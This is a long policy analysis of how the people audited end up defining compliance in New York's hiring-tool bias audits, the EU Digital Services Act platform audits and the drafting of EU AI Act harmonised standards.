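Suppose one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
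| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job B | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.56 |
| Both jobs together | 70 of 200 (35%) | 66 of 200 (33%) | 0.94 |

The tool favours men for job A and women for job B, and both ratios are well below 0.8. When the two jobs are pooled, the disparities nearly cancel out and the ratio is 0.94. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show that women who applied for job A were at a disadvantage. Parity gave DCWP a similar example of a tool that treats applicants fairly for nursing jobs but discriminates in engineering.

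Pooling can also make a fair tool look bad. Suppose a tool selects half of the applicants for job C and a tenth of the applicants for job D, regardless of sex. If 150 men and 50 women apply for C, and 50 men and 150 women apply for D, the tool selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women overall. The pooled ratio is 0.50, although neither job shows any disparity. A vendor that holds the data can calculate the ratio with and without pooling before it decides what to give the auditor.

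There are good reasons to allow some pooling of data across employers. ADP argued that separate audits would duplicate work and burden small businesses. Small samples also produce erratic ratios, and some groups in DCWP's "culture fit" example have only four people. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that auditors use only as much of other employers' data as they needed to reach a meaningful conclusion, and keep it separate from the employer's own. DCWP did not adopt this proposal.

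### The audits that vendors bought before the law

Vendors had been commissioning audits for some time. HireVue told DCWP in 2022 that employers should be able to rely on a vendor's audit instead of arranging their own. It added that an audit should test a tool against well-established industry and legal standards and explain the tool's purposes and limits in language a layperson could follow. That is good advice, but HireVue had kept the final report of its own ORCAA audit behind a non-disclosure agreement, and a vendor's summary is a poor guide to what the auditor did not examine.

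The pymetrics audit was more open. Wilson, Ghosh, Jiang and colleagues published it in 2021 as a case study, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Pymetrics had built its software to test itself for adverse impact using the four-fifths rule, and the researchers checked whether it did what the company claimed. The rule came from federal practice, so pymetrics had not invented a test to suit itself. But software can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still choose employees badly or disadvantage disabled candidates. Customers could not have learned of either limitation from the "third-party" label in pymetrics' marketing.

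Wilson and colleagues defended cooperative audits as giving companies a reason to take part. This is a fair point, since uninvited researchers would not have seen the code. In his comments to DCWP, Chen said that companies often keep compliance audits secret under legal privilege so that they can fix what the auditor finds without incriminating themselves. He still thought that paying for one's own audit created an unavoidable conflict of interest, and complained that some companies censored their audits heavily or used academic publication to gain credibility. He wanted the city to employ its own auditors.

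### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The main early study of the law is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as a candidate might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

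Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study does not show how many of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside DCWP's three cases. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have put the report somewhere the students did not look, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation because they do not know whether the law applies. They therefore could not calculate what share of the employers covered by the law had complied.

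Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That is a real effect of the law, but it may not help candidates if the human recruiters are more biased than the tools. Another company published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

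The published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken its report down before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions, but it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

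An employer has a financial reason not to publish a bad audit result. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination suit that relied on the published figures could cost much more. The evidence is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it.

The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not apply for them, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The study also dates from the law's first months. These limits do not change the main difficulty, which comes from letting employers decide privately whether the law applies to them.

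### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could not show how many others had wrongly decided that they did not need one.

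DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those companies. In testimony on another bill, it reported that it had received few complaints and described its approach as "education-first". But candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Also, when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the matter up with the employer.

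Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could but rarely did. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, review published audits more closely and use the city's technical staff more. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

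These changes should put much more pressure on employers that publish a poor audit than on those that publish none. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who advise employers, were still citing the Comptroller's findings as a sign of where regulation was heading. They also pointed to Illinois, which since January 2026 has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use.

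## Who defined compliance in the first audits under Europe's Digital Services Act?

The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) were published in late 2024, and the audited platforms supplied many of the definitions that the auditors used. The Act applies these audits to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them, so they cannot decide privately that the law does not apply to them, as employers can under New York's audit law. Article 37 requires each of them to commission an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. The audit covers duties such as acting on reports of illegal content, protecting children and limiting "systemic risks" to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The platform chooses and pays the auditor.

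### Whose benchmarks does the auditor use?

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits. Under Article 5, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance before the auditor tests anything. Under Article 10, the auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information and decides how large a deviation to tolerate. The auditor's conclusion for each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

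The platform is not allowed to influence the auditor's choice of tests, samples or evidence, but the auditor starts from the platform's own definition of compliance.

Facebook, for example, interprets its duty to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way as a 72-hour limit. Suppose an auditor confirms that Facebook meets this limit, but thinks it far too long for a politician who loses an account in the week before an election. Article 8 lets the auditor add remarks on the benchmark to a conclusion that is still positive. One of the regulation's explanatory, non-binding recitals recommends this when a platform complies "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider". But Article 8 also defines a negative conclusion as a finding that the platform did not comply with the duty. Since the duty comes from the Act, not from Facebook, the auditor could instead reject the 72-hour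 limit and fail Facebook. The regulation leaves room for both approaches, so an auditor who wants to avoid a dispute with a client can defend the milder one.

Other provisions call for more judgement. Another recital expects an auditor examining the protection of children to understand which measures would be appropriate on that service. Articles 13 and 14 require the auditor to analyse whether the platform identified its systemic risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are effective. The auditor could not determine either just by confirming that the platform followed its own procedure.

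While these rules were still a draft, *Auditing platforms under the DSA* (Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) criticised the use of benchmarks and metrics to assess the likelihood and severity of risks. It also called for the Commission to encourage or require auditors to consult civil society groups, users and independent experts. The final Article 13 has the auditor check whether the platform tested its assumptions with the people most affected, but does not require the auditor to talk to them. The paper's criticism focused more on false precision than on who supplied the numbers, but consultation would have given auditors a source of criteria other than the client.

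### "Management's definition"

Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. In June 2025, Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* described what he found in most of the reports, using EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as the main examples.

Auditors must attach their contracts to their reports, so anyone can read what EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner. Under the contract, EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". EY also wrote in its report that Meta was responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". For each duty, EY copied the Act's wording as its criterion and added "management's definition" if Meta had one. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the Act in substance or told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

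The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta set the threshold for Facebook at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour geo-block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to the infringer. Meta had not defined "without undue delay" for reports from trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise.

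The audits did find faults. Meta (2024) reported five across Facebook and Instagram. Its advertising archive did not give enough context on why it had removed some advertisements, its transparency reports lacked required breakdowns, and users of Facebook Dating could not turn off recommendations based on their activity. Facebook's main service did offer a feed without profiling, but campaigners complained that the setting did not persist. EY did not mention this. An auditor working only from the Act's wording can easily notice a missing option, but has to decide that the Act requires a lasting choice before objecting to an option that keeps resetting.

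Platforms influenced the scope as well. EY's first audit of YouTube (Google, 2024) includes an attached list of "management's determinations" of which provisions the service had complied with and which did not apply to it. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* (2024) mentions provisions that platforms had decided were not obligations and had treated as out of scope. Many such exclusions are harmless, because parts of the Act are addressed to regulators or small companies, but others require judgement. For example, X, formerly Twitter, decided that its service is neither aimed mainly at minors nor used mainly by them, so its 2025 auditor did not check whether X explains its terms in language that children can understand.

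The auditors also limited what they would vouch for. In the YouTube report, EY declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", saying that algorithms may be biased or fail to work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel thought these risks were reasons to look harder. EY did inspect the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system, and confirmed that its main parameters matched Google's public description. This gives users some confidence in the description, but doesn't tell them whether the system promotes harmful videos.

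When auditors avoid stating what a duty requires, they can also reach the same verdict by different tests without readers noticing. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms let influencers declare that a post is advertising. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they seemed to understand the duty differently and examined it with varying rigour. If they did understand it differently, their criteria lacked the reliability required by ISAE 3000, the standard most first-round auditors used.

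X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more demanding. It used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language, and disclosed the benchmark it applied. It also reported seeing no evidence of "robust and effective" assessments of X's risks. FTI found many more problems than the accounting firms did, though Holznagel acknowledges that X may simply have complied less. FTI was also one of only two auditors that did not use ISAE 3000, and KPMG, a competitor, thought it unclear what standard FTI had used to reach reasonable assurance. FTI's work shows that an auditor can interpret the Act and still complete an audit, but not that FTI's interpretations were correct.

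### The duties that auditors skipped

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions, and KPMG reached none on TikTok's compliance with six. The Commission was already investigating the platforms over these duties, which included some of the most important in the Act, such as assessing systemic risks and protecting minors.

EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. The group advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

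The regulation lets an auditor explain why it could not reach a conclusion with enough confidence. But it requires high confidence, not certainty, and any auditor could miss evidence held by somebody else. EY confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on its work. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty because of an investigation, and he would have expected auditors to look more closely at those duties. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

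FTI did not follow the group's advice. Although the Commission was investigating how X handled systemic risks, FTI gave X negative conclusions on that subject, the only ones any platform received in the first round. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not provide the assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline content up but limits its circulation. FTI objected that X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, without considering whether it might also create risks.

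X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm in the European Contact Group. In BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X is responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on systemic risk.

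Albert infers that X picked an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. The order of events is consistent with this, but X may have had other reasons, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Whatever its reasons, the new audit neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's most serious findings.

BDO examined only the design of X's procedures for another 14 provisions, because X reported that nothing had happened during the audit period that would trigger them. One of these provisions requires X to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform as large as X had no such users in ten months, so the result probably depends a great deal on what X counts as frequent.

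### Did the Commission reach the same conclusions?

Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings is one way to test whether company definitions made the audits too lenient. The critics would have a strong case if auditors had passed a platform on a duty the Commission later found it had breached. The cases below are the clearest candidates for this.

| Platform and duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding |
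|---|---|---|
| X: "verified" badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | BDO, 2025: none | Breach, December 2025 |
| Facebook: reporting illegal content, researchers' access to data | EY, 2024: none | Preliminary finding of breach |
| Facebook: keeping out children under 13 | EY, 2024: none | Preliminary finding of breach, 2026 |
| TikTok: researchers' access to data | KPMG, 2024: none | Preliminary finding of breach |
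| Temu: assessing risks from illegal products | No report by December 2025 | Breach and fine, 2026 |
| Pornhub: protecting minors | FTI, 2025 and 2026: negative | Preliminary finding of breach, 2026 |
| Stripchat: protecting minors | 2025: positive | Preliminary finding of breach, 2026 |

The first five rows have no audit conclusion to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which led to a €120 million fine, concerned the kind of duty on which BDO had given no conclusion. The news report *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA* describes findings on researchers' access and on reporting illegal content, which also concern duties that EY and KPMG had skipped. These gaps match the Commission's cases because most auditors give no conclusion on duties it is investigating. The Commission investigates where it suspects a breach, so this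 practice removes the cases that would best show whether auditors are too lenient.

Sarah K (2026) reviews the more recent cases in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Commission described Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 as "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not given enough weight to outside evidence on how many of them use its services. It also found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. An auditor who checked only that a risk assessment existed and followed the company's method could miss these faults in the companies' reasoning.

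The Commission also criticised Pornhub, Stripchat and two other pornography sites for relying on visitors to declare their own age. FTI had already rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, but Stripchat's auditor found nothing wrong. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists Stripchat as the only platform with a fully positive result, which KPMG inferred from the auditor's conclusions on each article.

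Stripchat is the best available example of an auditor passing what the Commission would not. But it is one case, and the Commission's finding is preliminary. The Commission also did not publish its guidelines on protecting minors until July 2025, so the auditor may have applied an older, looser standard of what was appropriate. That would support the view that the choice of criteria decided the result, but it would not show that Stripchat's own definitions were to blame.

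In the second round of audits, according to KPMG, 43% of conclusions were negative on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to appeal. On the duty to assess systemic risks, only 5% were negative, while 45% were positive with comments and 18% of auditors reached no conclusion. The notification duty is fairly concrete, but there is no settled benchmark for risk assessment. Platforms may be better at assessing risks than at sending notifications, but Albert's review of the first round suggests that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process, which is an easier test to pass. For example, the Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one, but they did not propose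 a threshold or name a feature that should have triggered an assessment.

Auditors sometimes make a substantive judgement on a vague duty. In the second round of audits, one auditor failed a platform under the ban on manipulative design because it used endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

### Is it the auditor's job to interpret the law?

The auditors have a reasonable argument for leaving definitions to their clients. Courts and regulators, not accountants, have the authority to interpret the DSA. If each audit firm chose its own definition of "timely", two platforms with the same record could get different results, and a platform could spend money meeting a standard that a court later rejected. A platform also has to adopt a working definition before it can train staff or build software.

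Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act. An auditor who adopts the platform's definition of compliance without questioning it is assessing whether the platform met its own standard. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks the disagreement would help companies, regulators and the public work out what the Act requires.

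His argument is stronger than the auditors' because interpreting a duty for an audit does not settle the law. An auditor could report that Facebook met its 72-hour limit and explain why that limit does or doesn't seem timely, and the Commission could still disagree. Auditors who stay silent on the question are still interpreting the duty, because a positive conclusion based on the 72 hours implies that 72 hours is acceptable, even if EY disclaims legal opinions in the contract.

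Meta's definitions were not necessarily wrong. Three days may be a sensible limit for most complaints, and a shorter one could lead to careless decisions. The audits show that Meta chose the limit and that EY did not visibly challenge it, but not whether a court would have chosen a different one.

The reports also had a benefit that even Holznagel acknowledges. They revealed that Meta took "frequently" to mean seven infringements in a year, which outsiders could not readily have known before. Users, campaigners and regulators can now object to that figure, compare it with other platforms' and see where Meta has no definition. Outsiders learn much less from most employers in New York. But publication puts no pressure on a platform unless someone with the power to act on the reports reads their several hundred repetitive pages.

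### What changed in the 2025 and 2026 reports

By December 2025, 23 platforms and search engines had published second-round audits. According to KPMG, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG carries out these audits itself, so it has an interest in presenting them as useful, but it also reported that the auditors disclosed their testing methods inconsistently.

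Some of the improvement is probably real. For instance, auditors reached far fewer negative conclusions on advertising archives and transparency reports. But the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the average improves when an auditor reaches none on a duty that the platform would have failed. X no longer had any negative conclusions on individual duties after BDO replaced FTI as its auditor.

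The overall opinions are even harder to interpret. Nineteen platforms received a negative opinion, because a single failure is enough for one. X's opinion was negative only because of the ten provisions BDO had not tested, while Facebook and Instagram, in a similar position, received no overall opinion.

Platforms continued to supply the definitions. EY's second-round audit of Google Play (Google, 2025) again includes the list of provisions with which the service had complied. When Meta signed up to the EU's code of practice on disinformation in January 2025, it attached conditions about how it would be audited, including that it "shall define, prior to the audit, the relevant benchmarks and thresholds" (Meta, 2025). It also declined to sign up to three measures on misinformation because they overlapped with its fact-checking commitments and would create "undue duplication and complexity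 for an audit". Meta promised to keep the related policies, so users may have lost nothing, but an auditor has fewer commitments to check.

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, predicted that the disinformation code would enter the audits in the third round, which covers 2025 and 2026. Only platforms that sign the code face an audit against it, and they can choose which parts to sign, as Meta did.

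The most promising change is the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are much more specific about how platforms should protect minors. Under the guidelines, asking users their age is no longer enough on its own, and features such as location tracking should be off by default. The guidelines are not binding, but Compact anticipated that platforms might use them as benchmarks and explain any departures, and that auditors could then challenge the explanations.

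*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the reports available on 1 December 2026, when some platforms had yet to publish. Most companies compared their child protection processes with the guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Snapchat had added the risks of children under 13 getting onto the service and of criminals recruiting minors. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and gave Pornhub a second negative conclusion on protecting minors.

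A platform can still overstate how well it follows the guidelines. Meta described them as "fully integrated" the same year the Commission issued its preliminary finding about children under 13. But an auditor who doubts such a claim can now point to a text that the client did not write. The guidelines do not clarify what "timely" means for complaints about blocked accounts, or what "frequently" means in the rule on suspending users.

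These audits will soon extend to ChatGPT, which the European Commission classes as a very large search engine in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will therefore have to choose an auditor and supply its own benchmarks. The audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish the first report within a year of that date. For risks from chat functions built on large language models, a recital directs the auditor to start by assessing the company's own controls.

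## Who writes the standards behind the EU's AI Act?

Each platform supplies the definitions for its own audit under the DSA, whereas a technical committee writes them for everyone under the EU's AI Act. But the committee's members include employees of companies that will have to follow those definitions. Most providers of "high-risk" AI will then check their own compliance.

### From the law to a checklist

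The Act's high-risk category covers AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and other sensitive uses, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and secure. These duties are general. For instance, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not specify how representative is enough.

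Since 1985 the EU has left such details in product law to private standards bodies. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request for standards, which for AI went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The national bodies put each draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

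This citation turns the text into a harmonised standard with legal force. A provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume that the provider complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance some other way.

### Where self-assessment comes in

For most high-risk systems, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its own technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Regulators can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to read them before the system goes on sale.

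Some systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need one. Even then, a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may choose internal control instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms a similar option for products. If product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI, provided it also follows standards covering all the Act's requirements for such AI. The committee's standards can therefore determine both whether an outsider checks a system and what the check involves.

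A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, even if Annex III lists its use. New York employers make a similar judgement about their hiring software. But the EU provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so a regulator can at least find the decision and question it.

### What is an acceptable risk?

Article 9 requires the provider to reduce a system's risks until the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is "acceptable". Suppose a company can sell either of two versions of a program that screens job applications. Version A wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Version B wrongly rejects 13% of both. Human recruiters wrongly reject 15% of the men and 20% of the women.

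An engineer can measure all these figures, but the figures don't determine which version is acceptable. Version B treats men and women equally, but turns away a larger number of qualified people of both sexes. Both versions make fewer mistakes than the recruiters, which may or may not be good enough for a woman whom version A rejects.

A standard could set a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. Or it could require the company to choose its own limit, justify it and keep a record. Committee members will find the procedure easier to agree on, partly because no single number would suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. But it lets the company set the criterion for its own audit. The chatbot company's 24-hour rule would meet such a standard as long as the company had written down its reasons.

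Standards bodies tend to prefer procedures. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged this in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. He said that this preference "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gave the example of a company that completes every required step for finding and correcting bias in its data. The company would comply with the law, but its system might still discriminate.

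The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes the problem harder. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee that sets a maximum error rate is interpreting the word "acceptable", but if it sets none, each provider chooses its own.

*Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes a related dilemma. The standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but people with opposing interests may never reach a consensus, especially since the science of measuring bias is unsettled. The committee has run into this difficulty. Davenport, the convenor of the working group on data and bias, outlined a draft standard on bias in his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. He wrote "help welcomed" next to the heading "Measures of bias".

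### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made one. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others named as members in those people's posts, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar sources. Of the 143 people it identified, 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

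The list is incomplete, since the Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts and the Observatory could not confirm every membership. The Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems optimistic, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from doing so.

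The Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many members answered or who counted as independent. Two months earlier, the Commission had told the Observatory that industry still made up the majority.

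The two counts may differ less than they appear to. Companies make up 38% of the Observatory's sample, and the Observatory reaches a majority only by adding consultancies. If some of the questionnaire's "independents" are consultants, both counts could fit much the same committee. The dispute would then be about whose interests the consultants represent, which is hard to settle because they don't have to disclose their clients. Deloitte and EY, which also audit platforms under the DSA, each have several people on the committee.

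The members of national committees are easier to count because some committees publish their lists. These committees also matter more, because the national bodies hold the votes. The Observatory found that industry supplied more than half of the members of the AI committees in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which still helps set European standards after Brexit. Civil society supplied 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members.

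Headcounts also don't measure how unevenly the work is shared. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Participants who already have an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and according to Shrishak, the closer a standard is to a company's own policy, the easier it is for the company to comply.

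### The case for having industry in the room

The Commission argues that turning legal duties into technical requirements takes people who know how the systems work. It also considers it reasonable for companies that will use the standards to help write them. The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

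This is a good argument against banning company engineers, but it does not justify keeping their employers' names private, because the committee could publish those names without losing anybody's expertise. The Commission's only reply on disclosure was that somebody would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. Commission officials cannot look up the employers either, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

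The procedure does limit what a single company can do. Companies, charities and public bodies can all join a national committee, which must reach a common position by consensus. Microsoft employees have regularly headed at least three national delegations, but a head of delegation must present the position agreed at home. Anyone can comment during the enquiry. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

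A dispute over the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is the best available test of these safeguards. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also JTC 21's editor for this item. ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, which the expert said would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. Other members of JTC 21 resisted, the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote a new one.

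The outcome suggests that the safeguards can stop a definition that doesn't match the Act, even one with powerful backers. They worked partly because the Act states that its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which made the mismatch clear. The Commission would find it harder to reject a weak reading of "acceptable", which the Act does not define. The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

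### What outsiders run into

EU law guarantees small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests a place in standard-setting. Each is represented by an EU-funded organisation. None of these organisations can vote, and their influence varies. The small-business organisation convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, though many of the businesses it represents will be selling AI themselves. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. Campaign groups such as 5Rights, which works on children's rights, also take part.

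The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but that money has to cover all standards, not just those for AI. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the Observatory that collecting comments and attending meetings was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert heard people from seven countries make similar points in a meeting, then realised they all had the same line manager.

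Much of the debate also takes place at ISO and its sister body, the IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international standards from those two bodies. The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, and would need roughly twice the staff time to follow both those and JTC 21's.

Secrecy makes it difficult for participants to ask for outside help. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body. The code of conduct is a little less strict than the Observatory suggests. It bars members from naming other participants without their consent when using information from outside the official minutes. But the minutes are not public.

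In November 2026, after a complaint from the Observatory, the Ombudsman decided that the Commission had done nothing improper. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records her finding that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had cited very few AI standards by then, so her finding is better evidence about its procedures than about how strictly it will judge a vague threshold.

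### Late standards and later deadlines

The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October. Companies can use it to show that they meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A rule on acceptable residual risk would most naturally belong in a separate standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which was still a draft when it went out for enquiry in May. According to a government fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. Many of the published documents, including a report on environmentally sustainable AI, are not harmonised standards.

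The Digital Omnibus amended the Act to postpone its high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were late standards and guidance, as well as member states' delays in setting up authorities. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of slowing JTC 21 on purpose, but they offered no proof. The committee is attempting to standardise fundamental rights for the first time, and could easily be slow without deliberate obstruction.

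Even the new dates leave providers little time. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft standard on logging, is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers of Annex III systems will then have about three months before the rules apply.

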